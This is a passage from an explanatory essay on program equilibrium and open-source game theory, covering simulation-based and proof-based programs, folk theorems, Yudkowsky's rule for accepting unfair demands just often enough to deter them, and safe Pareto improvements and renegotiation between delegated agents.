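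Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can switch to a program that makes any move it likes without changing what the other side observes. If both players can do this, and neither randomises over which program to submit, reading code adds no equilibria to those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection, so cooperation depends entirely on inspection. In the colour game, it leaves two equilibria, one where both players choose green and one where both choose purple. Once a fair bit has picked one of these, a player who expects the other to follow the bit does best to follow it too, even if neither can check the other's code. But B can't make that choice if its designer has already built it to play purple whatever the bit is.

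## Programs that simulate each other

If B is a large neural network, A may be unable to prove anything about it, but A can still run B and see what it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the obvious plan is to run the opponent, cooperate if it cooperates, and defect otherwise. This works if only one player does it. If both do, the first program runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on without end, so neither ever produces a move.

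### Copying, with a small chance of stopping

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) breaks the loop of mutual simulation with a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability ε, say 5%. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Later papers call this program the ε-grounded Fair Bot.

When two of these programs meet, every run has a 5% chance of ending the chain. The chain takes 1/ε = 20 runs on average and goes past 100 runs in about 0.6% of games. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies the move of the program it ran, so both players cooperate. The program cooperates with an unconditional defector only 5% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, the defector averages 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Defecting gives no advantage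 as long as ε is at most one half.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Although the programs play only once, cooperating without running a simulation corresponds to the first round, and copying the simulated opponent's move corresponds to a later round. Other strategies for repeated games can be turned into programs the same way if they respond only to the opponent's last move, and the programs inherit the strategies' properties.

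In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the host, Filan, pointed out that the long chain of simulations is somewhat wasteful. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random and skip the runs. A partner that limits its simulation time is a worse problem. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that gives its simulation one second and defects if the time runs out, so it can defect against a partner that was about to cooperate.

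### One simulation is not enough

Copying colours works badly in the colour game. Suppose A plays green with probability ε and otherwise copies B, while B plays purple with probability ε and otherwise copies A. Each agent plays each colour about half the time, but each runs its own chain of simulations with its own random draws. Their choices are therefore independent, and each agent again averages about 0.75. If ε is 0.05 and A faces a rock that always plays purple, A copies purple 95% of the time and the rock's designer averages 1.9.

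A could instead check whether B follows a public bit that nobody can influence. With probability ε, A follows the bit without running B. Otherwise, it runs B on the same bit and follows the bit if B did. If B didn't, A uses the earlier fallback of choosing green with probability 1/3. Two agents built like this both follow the bit and average 1.5.

A purple rock still does too well. When the bit is purple, the rock seems to be following it, and the designer gets 2. When the bit is green, A usually catches the rock and falls back, which gives the designer 0.95 × 4/3 on average. Over both cases the designer averages about 1.63, more than a fair partner would get. (A harsher fallback, green two times in three, would prevent this, but then a hostile B could hold A to about 1/3 whenever the bit is green.)

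The proof-based agent avoided the problem by requiring a proof for both values of the bit. The equivalent here is to run B on both values, but then every run that doesn't stop starts two more, so new runs start faster than old ones end. Emery Cooper and colleagues, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that the chance of finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5.3% if ε is 5%. They encountered this problem with three players, where each program runs two others.

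### Rebuilding a history from shared random numbers

Their solution makes all the simulations stop at the same point. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input, and a program that runs another can choose which list to give it. Suppose first that A and B receive the same list. A then does the following.

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
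2. If T is 0, A makes its opening move.
3. Otherwise, A reconstructs T earlier rounds. For round 1 it runs both programs, B and itself, on the list with the first T numbers removed. For round 2 it removes T − 1 numbers, and so on, until it removes just one.
4. It applies its policy, a rule that turns a history of moves into the next move.

Say ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Then T is 3. A runs the programs on the list starting at 0.04 for round 1, at 0.81 for round 2 and at 0.35 for round 3, and then makes its own move in round 4.

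Each simulated program runs the same steps on a shorter list and is therefore in an earlier round, so the process must end. B also can't tell whether it is in a simulation. If its list starts at 0.35, it can work out that it is in round 3, but not whether somebody removed a 0.62 from the front. Similarly, players of a repeated game with a 10% chance of ending after each round never know which round is the last.

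With two players, running every simulation separately takes 3ᵀ runs, or about 3.5 billion if T is 20. Nearly all of these are duplicates, because each round needs only two different simulations, or 40 for all 20 rounds. If the programs store their results, the average running time is finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε.

The programs may also have private random numbers, and if B uses them, it could make one move in A's simulation and another in the real game. So whenever a simulated program reads its private numbers, the history contains a special symbol instead of its move, and the policy can punish that. Cooper and colleagues penalise any reading of the numbers because, by Rice's theorem, no program can always decide whether they affected the move. Filan doubted that independent authors would think of punishing this, since a player might well consider its private randomness no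 one else's concern. Oesterheld agreed that this was reasonable and said that some games may not need the punishment.

### The folk theorem and the no-gain guarantee

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs, a result about which payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium. For any average payoffs that the players could reach with a common random signal and that give each player strictly more than its minimax value, some program equilibrium of this kind produces exactly those payoffs if ε is small enough.

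The theorem assumes all the programs use the same ε and the same list. It also compares A's partner only with programs that halt against A with probability 1. A program that deviates from the scheme is sure to halt if, roughly, it never calls itself, makes finitely many calls of its own, finishes whenever those calls finish, and never removes more than a fixed number of entries from the list.

In the colour game, the fair lottery gives each agent 1.5, more than the minimax value of 2/3, so some equilibrium supports the lottery. In one suitable program, A looks at the first number on its list each round. A plays green if that number is in the lower half of its possible range (0 to ε in round 1, ε to 1 afterwards) and purple otherwise. If B departed from the lottery in any earlier round, A plays green with probability 1/3 instead.

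In the example above, the lottery gives green, purple, green and purple in rounds 1 to 4. A purple rock departs from this sequence in rounds 1 and 3, so A uses its fallback in round 4, even though the rock would have matched the lottery in that round.

The no-gain guarantee follows from the definition of equilibrium. No admissible B earns more against A than the equilibrium partner's 1.5, even if B's designer wrote it after studying A's code. A direct check gives the same result. In the round where B leaves the lottery, the colours differ and B gets 0 instead of 1 or 2. In later rounds A uses its fallback, and B averages at most 4/3.

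If A follows a public bit regardless of what B does, it has the same guarantee without simulating anybody, but a hostile B can hold it to 0. With the simulated history, B can leave A with nothing only by deviating for the first time in the round that turns out to be real, and the chance of that is at most ε. A is therefore guaranteed at least (1 − ε) × 2/3, or 0.66 if ε is 1%. That is almost the proof-based agent's 2/3, and A doesn't have to understand B's code.

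The theorem assumes that B halts and leaves the payoffs undefined if it doesn't. But a designer could submit a B that runs forever, and A would then simulate it forever. A could set a time limit and treat a B that exceeds it as having left the lottery, but this would also penalize honest partners that happen to be slow. A reply to *A failed solution to open-source game theory* suggested giving each program a budget of computing steps, part of which it can pass on to the programs it runs.

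The other is that the designer cannot influence or foresee the list. A designer who knew the list in advance could submit an honest B when it leads to purple, for a payoff of 2, and a purple rock when it leads to green, for a payoff of about 4/3. The average is about 1.67.

Cooper and colleagues suggest one way for players to make their own list. Each player puts a random seed in its program, and the programs XOR the seeds and generate the list from the result. This works if the players choose their seeds independently. But Samin's designer can read A's seed and try different seeds for B until the list leads to purple, as in the attack on hashing. A finite seed also limits the number of rounds, and a program can detect when it is in the last possible round and therefore isn't being simulated.

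### Without shared randomness

If the agents have only private random numbers, no program equilibrium can achieve payoffs outside the set given by Tennenholtz's theorem, and the best equal split in that set is 0.75 each.

In the simulation scheme, A now has to run B on A's own list, while B runs A on B's list. Each may reconstruct a history in which their moves always match. Oesterheld told Filan that such a history is "all complete fiction". The real moves come from different lists and fail to match half the time.

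In some games this does no harm. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 1, plus 2 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. Each player's move adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so it doesn't matter how the moves are correlated. Cooper and colleagues prove that in games like this their programs can reach every payoff in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared randomness, except payoffs exactly at the minimax value. Correlation does matter in the colour game, because the payoffs depend on whether the moves match.

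In other games, simulation-based programs can't even reach all of Tennenholtz's payoffs. The counterexample has three numbered pirates with 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If anybody defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and the others get nothing, unless two pirates have hired lawyers.
- If two or more hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the remaining pirate does.
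- If only one hires a lawyer and nobody defects, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.

Two pirates can always limit the third to a payoff of 9, so Tennenholtz's theorem covers full cooperation, which gives each pirate 10. Programs that compare each other's text can sustain full cooperation, and so can programs that simulate each other and have a shared list.

Suppose the pirates have only private lists, and pirate 1 decides to defect with probability 3/4. She bases the decision on a number so far down her list that it is the same in every round anyone simulates from that list. Pirates 2 and 3 simulate her on their own lists. Each sees her defect with probability at most 3/4, independently of what she really does and of what the other sees. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so at most 9/16 of the time, and she averages at least 10.75. If they respond by defecting, she averages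 at least 10.66, so she gains by leaving the agreement in either case.

Cooper and colleagues show that no other simulation-based program does better in this game. They count a program as simulation-based if it uses the other programs only by running them, against each other or against further simulation-based programs. (Without this last restriction, a program could run its opponent against something that compares texts, and learn about the opponent's text from the reply.)

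The proof gives each program a depth, which is the number of layers of simulation that its random numbers lead to. A program can detect a deviation only if it is deeper than the deviating program. Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever her depth is at least d, where d is the greatest depth that she reaches with probability 3/4 or more. If pirate 2 only defects in response, she isn't deterred, because she still averages at least 10.5. Lawyers deter her only if pirate 2 has at least a 3/4 chance of detecting her defection, so he must reach depth d + 1 with at least that probability. But then he could defect whenever his depth is at least d + 1, and pirate 1 could deter him only by reaching depth d + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which she doesn't do because d is the greatest depth she reaches that often.

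Simulating an opponent's program more than once can help. In another of their examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 (fair) or keeps everything (greedy). If player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if the simulation is fair, player 2 can be greedy a quarter of the time and average $2.25 instead of $2. If player 1 runs it twice, on separate random numbers, and sends the money only if both simulations are fair, player 2 can no longer gain by being greedy. Player 1's program halts because player 2's program doesn't simulate anybody. How far such methods can go in two-player games is still an open question.

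The answer would make little difference to A, because 0.75 is only slightly more than the 2/3 it can guarantee without looking at B.

### Too many equilibria

Even with a shared list, the folk theorem doesn't single out the fair lottery. A lottery that picks green with probability g gives A a payoff of 1 + g and B a payoff of 2 − g, so both agents get more than 2/3 for every g from 0 to 1. The theorem supports all of these splits, as well as wasteful outcomes such as 0.7 each.

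Two sound programs can therefore expect different lotteries. Even when the difference is small, the long memory that lets them detect a rock can greatly reduce their payoffs. Suppose A's lottery picks green half the time, B's picks it 40% of the time, and the two otherwise use the same list and the same rules. They disagree in 10% of rounds. If ε is 1%, about 91% of games have at least one disagreement in the simulated history, and both agents then use their fallbacks and average 2/3. Overall, each averages about 0.73, whereas A would have averaged 1.3 and B 1.4 if both had ignored the history.

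Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about folk theorems. Game theorists often welcome them because they show how much players can achieve, but the same theorems also allow many outcomes that are bad for everyone. He saw some advantage in the equilibrium payoffs forming a continuous region, since players might coordinate more easily there than among a few isolated points.

The agents also have to agree on how to use the randomness. According to Oesterheld, the programs still halt if they use slightly different values of ε, but the correspondence with a repeated game no longer holds. If they draw their numbers from two different public sources, they have no shared randomness.

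### When differently built programs cooperate

Programs that use different methods can sometimes cooperate with each other. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* considers four kinds of program for the prisoner's dilemma: his own ε-grounded Fair Bot, the proof-based FairBot, a version of PrudentBot, and a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. Any two of them cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to another program. Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, is incompatible with all four.

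The proof that the two Fair Bots cooperate is short. The simulating program either cooperates at once or copies the proof-based one, so it is easy to prove from the code that if the proof-based program cooperates, the simulating one does too. The proof-based program cooperates if it can prove that the simulating one will. By Löb's theorem, that proof exists, so both cooperate.

PrudentBot needed a small change because it requires proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector, and the ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates with such a defector with probability ε. The modified version requires only that the opponent would defect with at least some probability θ, and the two programs cooperate if θ is no more than 1 − ε. With ε at 5%, the modified PrudentBot cooperates if θ is 95% and defects if θ is 99%.

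The argument for the two Fair Bots also works for the fair lottery, with "follow the bit" in place of "cooperate". If A runs B on the public bit and B looks for a proof about A, both can follow the bit, as long as they share a convention about what it means. Oesterheld told Filan he was fairly sure that proof-based programs with shared randomness could support all the payoffs in the folk theorem, but that nobody had yet published a proof.

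## When the counterparty simply insists on its colour

Public bits, proofs and simulations help two willing agents share a fair lottery, but A still has to choose a colour when it meets a B that always plays purple.

Suppose A plays purple with probability a. The colours then match with probability a, and each match is worth 1 to A and 2 to the designer. So A averages a and the designer averages 2a.

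| A's response to a purple rock | Chance that A plays purple | A's average | Designer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Accept just often enough to remove the gain | 3/4 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Use the fallback that secures A's floor | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Follow a fair public bit anyway | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Punish B down to its minimax value | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

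The designer gets twice as much as A in every row, so A can punish the designer only by giving up some of its own payoff. If nobody had chosen B with A in mind, A should give way and take 1. But if A always gives way, the designer gets more from a B that insists on its colour than the 1.5 it would get from an honest one.

The no-gain guarantee requires 2a to be at most 1.5, so a can be at most 0.75. This is also the most that A can average against a purple rock without making the rock worth building. The fallback in the third row, which the proof-based and simulation-based agents used, lowers A's average by a further twelfth of a point. A still needs the fallback for any B whose behaviour it can't establish, because if A played purple three times in four and B turned out to play green, A would average only 0.5, below its floor of 2/3.

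### Accepting just often enough

The 75% in the second row comes from a rule that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and AI, proposed for agents with different ideas of fairness. The reference page *Ultimatum game* explains the rule with a game in which two players divide $10. The Proposer offers a split, and the Responder accepts or refuses it. If the Responder refuses, neither gets anything.

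Suppose the Responder thinks $5 each is fair. If it accepts everything, a Proposer who knows this will offer $1. If it refuses everything below $5, two players whose ideas of fairness differ by one cent end up with nothing. Yudkowsky's Responder accepts a low offer just rarely enough that the Proposer would earn more from a fair one. A $4 offer would leave the Proposer with $6, so the Responder accepts it slightly less than five times in six, or about 83% of the time. The Proposer then averages $4.98, against $5 for a fair offer, and the Responder averages $3.32.

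Two months after posting his puzzle, Samin applied the same rule to threats in general, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024). The acceptance rate in each case follows from one condition. Let F be what the insister would get from a fair deal, D what it gets if its demand succeeds, and C what it gets if the other side refuses. If A accepts with probability a, the insister averages aD + (1 − a)C. This is no more than F as long as

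a ≤ (F − C)/(D − C).

In the colour game F is 1.5, D is 2 and C is 0, so the formula gives 0.75 and A has to refuse a quarter of the time. One of Samin's examples is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In his version, a fair coin toss gives each driver 2, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and a crash gives each −100. The formula gives 102/105, so a driver can swerve about 97% of the time without making the threat worthwhile. A 3% risk of a crash is enough to deter the insister because a crash is much worse than a clash in the colour game.

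Other acceptance rates also deter insisting, but they waste more. A commenter on Samin's post had thought of accepting each offer with a probability equal to the share offered, so 40% of the time for $4 out of $10 and 10% of the time for $1. Samin replied that this works but refuses more often than necessary, since Yudkowsky's rule accepts these offers about 83% and 55% of the time.

If A accepts exactly 75% of the time, the designer gets 1.5 from either a rock or an honest partner and has no reason to prefer one. Lowering the rate to 74% reduces the designer's payoff from a rock to 1.48, so an honest partner becomes the better choice, and A gives up only 0.01.

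The rule began as advice about which deals to accept. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, described four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation gives each player 12 and constant defection gives each 8. A player who considers 12 each to be fair should turn down a deal that gives it 9 and the other player 14, because otherwise everyone who reads its code will offer only that. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other player. That deal is unfair, but the other player also does worse than under the fair one, so it gains nothing by asking for more.

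A deal like this needs the other side's cooperation, which a rock can't give. As Samin points out, the 2013 post didn't suggest accepting unfair bargains at random. Randomising lets A create the in-between outcome without B's agreement. If A accepts 75% of the time, A gets 0.75 on average and the designer gets 1.5.

This works only if A doesn't change its mind. Once B exists, A would get 1 instead of 0.75 by giving way every time. An agent that looks only at the consequences of its present choice, as causal decision theory recommends, would therefore give way, just as it would accept $1 in the ultimatum game. A designer who reads such an agent's code will foresee this, so A has to be a program that refuses a quarter of the time even when refusing can only lower its payoff. *Ultimatum game* acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from a formal theory of rational choice. The claim that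 every sufficiently rational agent would adopt the rule needs such a theory, but the no-gain guarantee in the colour game follows from arithmetic alone.

### When B demands better odds

A designer can ask for a better chance of purple instead of a guarantee. Suppose B follows a public lottery that nobody can influence, with a 75% chance of purple instead of 50%. If A always went along, the designer would average 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 and A would average 1.25. Under the rule, A accepts this lottery with probability 1.5/1.75, or about 0.857. This brings the designer's average back to 1.5 and leaves A with an average of about 1.07.

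This calculation holds only if a refusal leaves both agents with nothing, so A must refuse by playing the opposite of whatever the lottery returns. If A refused by always playing green, the agents would still match whenever the lottery came up green, and the designer would average about 1.54.

A can do slightly better by refusing only the purple results. It then follows every green result and five out of six purple ones. The designer averages 0.25 + 0.75 × 2 × 5/6 = 1.5, as before, but A averages 1.125, because it no longer throws away results that it likes. This table compares the two methods for several demands:

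| Chance of purple that B demands | A accepts the whole lottery | A's average | A's average if it refuses only purple results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 93.8% | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 75% | 85.7% | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| 90% | 78.9% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The designer averages 1.5 in every row, so greed costs A a good deal and brings the designer nothing.

### Refusals that B can't foresee

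A's refusals must come from private randomness. Suppose A instead computes them from a hash of B's code, refusing if the hash falls in the lowest quarter of its range. The designer can search over variants of the rock, as with the hashed coin toss, and each variant has a 75% chance of acceptance. The search takes 4/3 tries on average to find an accepted variant. A then accepts that variant every time, and the designer gets 2.

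Public random bits don't work either, even if nobody can predict them. If B can see that A is about to refuse, it can play green in that game and collect 1 instead of 0. The designer then averages 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75. A also does well, averaging 1.25, but the no-gain guarantee no longer holds. This B has in effect turned A's rule into a lottery with a 75% chance of purple, and A would have to apply the lower rate for such a lottery.

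In Samin's example of acausal trade, A has no private randomness, so it can only give way to a given rock or refuse it. To keep the no-gain guarantee, it has to refuse, so both get 0.

A refusal must also be final. Commenters on Samin's post asked what happens if the other side can make a better offer after a refusal. One imagined a Proposer who offers a 9:1 split, which the Responder accepts half the time, and then offers 5:5 if refused. The Proposer averages 7 and the Responder 3. Similarly, if a refused designer of a purple rock can return to the fair lottery, C is 1.5, the same as F, and the formula for the highest safe acceptance rate gives 0. Samin's answer was to reject all early offers, explain the policy, and accept or refuse at random only when the other side has reached its last offer. Another commenter wasn't satisfied, because a counterparty may have honest reasons to come back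 with a better offer, such as having learned that its alternatives are worse than it thought. A can't always distinguish this from a tactic.

### Honest disagreement

B may insist on purple more than half the time because its maker sincerely believes that purple deserves more. If B thinks a 60% chance of purple is fair, A treats this as a demand and accepts it 93.8% of the time. A then averages 1.31 and B averages 1.5, whereas an even lottery would have given each of them 1.5. B's maker, who expected 1.6, thinks that A is the unfair one. A small disagreement like this reduces the payoffs only slightly, but if A refused every lottery except an even one, both would get nothing.

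If both sides punish unfairness, both can end up with less than either considered fair. *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017) formalizes Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a set of outcomes where it doesn't feel exploited and having the players choose an efficient point from the overlap. In its prisoner's dilemma example, full cooperation gives each player 1, but each thinks that it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, it wants the other's payoff to drop below 0.8 by a tenth of its own shortfall. The best outcome that both accept gives each about 0.77, less than the 0.8 each thought fair for the other.

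Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2013 post discussed an alternative by Stuart Armstrong that wastes less. Each player gets the share the other player considers fair for it. If A thinks a fair split is 1.5 each and B thinks it is 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, then A gets 1.4 and B gets 1.5. Each player's payoff depends only on the other's opinion, so neither can gain by exaggerating its own claim.

But B doesn't lose anything by exaggerating either, since it gets 1.5 whether it concedes 1.4 to A or only 1. One commenter called agents that break such ties by hurting the other side "pirates", and argued that even a tiny penalty for unfair claims would deter them, whereas a penalty of zero leaves A's payoff up to them. Others replied that agents who can read each other's code and trust what they read could let the penalty shrink towards zero. Samin's A doesn't know who wrote B, so it has good reason to keep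 the penalty above zero.

A also has to decide whether to revise its idea of fairness after many refusals. A stubborn counterparty can teach it to accept less if it relents, but two honest agents whose views are far apart will keep losing out if neither does. One commenter on Samin's post noted that the waste looks small when players divide $10, but when a dispute has many dimensions and the parties hold very different views of fairness, it could be almost as bad as never giving in. Samin thought children learning to share might reasonably converge on a common standard, but agents facing true aliens probably shouldn't adjust theirs, and certainly not towards an asymmetric split.

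### Designers the rule doesn't deter

The 75% rate assumes that the designer values purple at 2 and green at 1. If purple is worth 5 to the designer and green still 1, a fair lottery gives the designer 3, and the highest safe rate is 3/5. The rate falls towards one half as the designer's preference for purple gets stronger. If A doesn't know the designer's payoffs, it could therefore accept half the time, which is safe against any designer who likes both colours at least as much as a clash. A would then average 0.5, the same as if it had ignored the rock and followed the fair bit. If the designer prefers a clash to green, the safe rate is lower still. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all.

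A designer may also have written B for many counterparts, some of whom always give way. If one in ten does so and the rest accept 74% of the time, a purple rock averages 0.9 × 1.48 + 0.1 × 2, or about 1.53, so building one is worthwhile again. To prevent that, the others would have to lower their acceptance rate to about 72%.

*Ultimatum game* suggests this could explain why people refuse low offers more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. In one experiment, responders offered $4 out of $10 accepted 79% of the time, but those offered $3 accepted only 45% of the time. A proposer who offered $3 would have averaged $3.15, far below the $5 the rule would allow. If more than one in 14 responders were pushovers who accepted $3 offers 90% of the time, and the rest accepted them 70% of the time, a proposer who offered $3 would average more than the $5 from an even split.

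A designer who wants to harm A is harder to deter. Suppose the designer subtracts some fraction s of A's payoff from its own, so that an honest partner is worth 1.5 − 1.5s to it and a purple rock is worth a(2 − s). The highest safe acceptance rate is then 1.5(1 − s)/(2 − s), which is about 71% when s is 0.1 and 50% when s is 0.5. If s is 1, A has to refuse every time to make the designer indifferent. If s is above 1, the designer prefers a clash to a fair lottery and no acceptance rate deters it, so A is left with only its payoff floor.

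Other designers pay no attention to incentives, and some rocks have no designer at all. A commenter on Samin's post asked about a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car. The driver should obviously swerve, but if agents always swerve for boulders, anyone who wants something from them has a reason to look like a boulder. Samin replied that an agent should swerve for natural boulders and hold firm against boulders that somebody put there to make it swerve. *Ultimatum game* makes the same distinction. If somebody designed a robot that rejects everything below $9, a Proposer who meets it should offer $9 at most 55% of the time. A field has no designer, so nobody should turn one down because it yields an unfair amount of grain.

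Samin's A can't tell whether a rock was aimed at it, because it doesn't know why B exists. If it gave way to every rock with an innocent-looking history, designers would give their rocks such histories. To keep its guarantee, A therefore has to refuse a quarter of the time even when it meets a purple rock that nobody aimed at it, which lowers its average payoff by 0.25 in each such meeting.

Another commenter doubted that the rule prevents threats. A gains from an acceptance rate that doesn't yield to B's demand, but B's designer also gains from a demand that doesn't yield to A's rate. The rule doesn't explain why the designer should be the one to adjust. In Samin's puzzle, the order of moves does. The designer reads A's rate before writing B, so although going first made A easy to rig, here it helps A. If B had come first, A's maker would read a finished rock and earn most by writing an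 A that gives way. What the two makers would do if each could try to go first is a separate question about the makers.

### Softening the clash

Refusing leads to a clash that leaves both agents with nothing, so both could gain if something milder replaced it. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this however the players would otherwise have played, so they can agree to it without agreeing on who would have won.

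Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2022, in a paper about people who send delegates to play games for them. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the concept generalises an idea that Oesterheld proposed in 2016 and Tobias Baumann published in 2017. In that earlier idea, an agent would give its successor a new, harmless goal and make it care about that goal slightly more than the original one, so that threats would target the new goal.

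*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates safe Pareto improvements with two parties who would by default go to war over a territory. They could avoid the fighting by instructing their delegates to hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning the territory as the war would have.

One way to build such an improvement is to replace the game with a gentler copy. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) does this for a version of Chicken. In the original game, a crash gives each driver −9, and two swerving drivers get 3 each. If one driver dares and the other swerves, the daring driver gets 5 and the swerving driver gets 1. The second driver can also concede outright, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, but nobody expects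 this because swerving always gives the second driver more. Using this option, payments between the drivers and deliberate randomising, the two can commit to a new game in which every payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. A crash now gives each driver −2, and two swerving drivers get 4 each. A driver who dares while the other swerves still gets 5, but the swerving driver now gets 3.

Halving a player's payoffs and adding a constant doesn't change which gambles the player prefers. So both drivers should play the new game as they would have played the old one, and whatever happens, neither does worse.

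The colour game has no improvement of this kind. Suppose the new game multiplies A's payoffs by some number m and adds b. The outcomes where both play green or both play purple are already efficient, meaning that neither player can gain without the other losing, so an improvement must leave their payoffs unchanged. A's payoffs of 2 and 1 must therefore stay the same, which is possible only if m is 1 and b is 0. A clash then still gives 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove this for two-player games in general, even if the players can also commit to destroying some of their own payoff. Payments between A and B don't help either, since the two matching outcomes already give the largest possible total, 3.

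According to the same paper, the players can get round this if they can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the game's outcome. This works in almost any game where the players' total payoff varies, including the colour game. But two agents who never communicate are unlikely to find a buyer.

### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues change only what happens in the game when the players fail to agree. Their example, the Scheduling Game, resembles the colour game. Two AI assistants have to pick a time for their principals to meet. The first slot gives the principals 3 and 1, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If the assistants pick different slots, both principals get 0.

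Each principal might think it best to submit a program that always picks their own favourite slot, expecting the other's program to yield to an unconditional demand. If both do this, their programs never meet. Reading each other's code doesn't prevent this, because each program is already final when the other reads it.

A renegotiating program adds a second stage to a default program, which can be as stubborn as its author likes.

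1. It checks that the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Each program names a set of outcomes that it would accept in place of that result, all of them at least as good for both players. A program can make its set depend on how the other program chooses its own.
4. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, and both programs play it. Otherwise they play their defaults.

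Programs can agree more easily when each names a set of outcomes instead of a single one. The first player can list its favourite slot and every outcome that is worse for both players. It then still gets 3 if the other side is generous, and gets something if the other side isn't.

Both players have to use the same rule for picking from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare this to agreeing on a programming language, and argue that the players have no reason to fight over which rule to use, because a player can make up for any rule by adjusting its set.

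Their main theorem concerns the least that a player gets in any efficient outcome. In the colour game, the efficient outcomes are the two matches and the lotteries between them. The worst of these for A is both playing purple, and the worst for B is both playing green. Each player gets 1 in its worst case. Under the theorem's assumptions, a player never expects to lose by extending its set far enough to secure this minimum for both. If both players do so, each gets at least 1, which is what it would have got by giving in completely.

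Each player must be sure that a program that doesn't renegotiate won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate, and that extending its own set won't lead the other player to withdraw outcomes it would otherwise have offered. Since the theorem shows only that players lose nothing by extending their sets, they must also extend them even when they expect no benefit. They don't need to agree on what is fair or expect the same result.

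The guarantee stops at 1 because if A's set also included outcomes better for B than this minimum and worse for A than A's favourite, B would have a reason to drop A's favourite from its own set. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may rationally decline to go beyond this minimum.

### What renegotiation does to the acceptance rate

Suppose A and B replace every clash with an outcome that pays each of them 1. If A still accepts a purple demand 75% of the time, the designer averages 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75. Insisting is now profitable because the designer loses less when A refuses, so A has to refuse more often. The gentler version of Chicken left the drivers' incentives unchanged because every payoff changed in the same way, whereas here only the clash payoff has changed.

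With C equal to 1, the highest safe acceptance rate is (1.5 − 1)/(2 − 1), or 0.5.

| What each agent gets after a refusal | Highest safe acceptance rate | A's average | Designer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1.5 |

A gains 0.25 from renegotiation and the designer gains nothing. In the last row, A gets 1 whether it accepts or refuses, so it could lower its acceptance rate below 50% without losing anything. The designer of an insisting B would then average less than 1.5.

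The colour game has no third colour that gives each agent 1, but the agents can produce this average with shared randomness. After a refusal, they use a public random number to pick one of three equally likely results: both play green, both play purple, or they clash. Each agent then averages (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1. Including the half of games in which A accepts, the agents play purple four times in six, play green one time in six, and clash one time in six. The proof-based bargainers reached the same lottery when one of them insisted on purple.

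For this to work, B needs a second stage that A can recognise in B's code, and it must use the same public random number as A and the same rule for picking an outcome. B must actually play green in one game out of six, although its default is to play purple always. It must also play purple when the number selects a clash, in which A plays green. If B switched to green in those games, it would collect 1 instead of 0 and raise the designer's average to about 1.67, so A has to verify in advance that B won't.

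B's designer must also accept that A will agree to purple only half the time. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) discusses the general problem that an agent may bargain harder because it expects a milder outcome if demands conflict. One proposed safeguard is participation independence, under which an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the safe Pareto improvement. A could test for this by running B against a version of A that never renegotiates. But a B that demands purple from everybody passes the test, even if its designer chose that demand only after reading in A's code that A would renegotiate. A therefore has to rely on the lower acceptance rate for protection.

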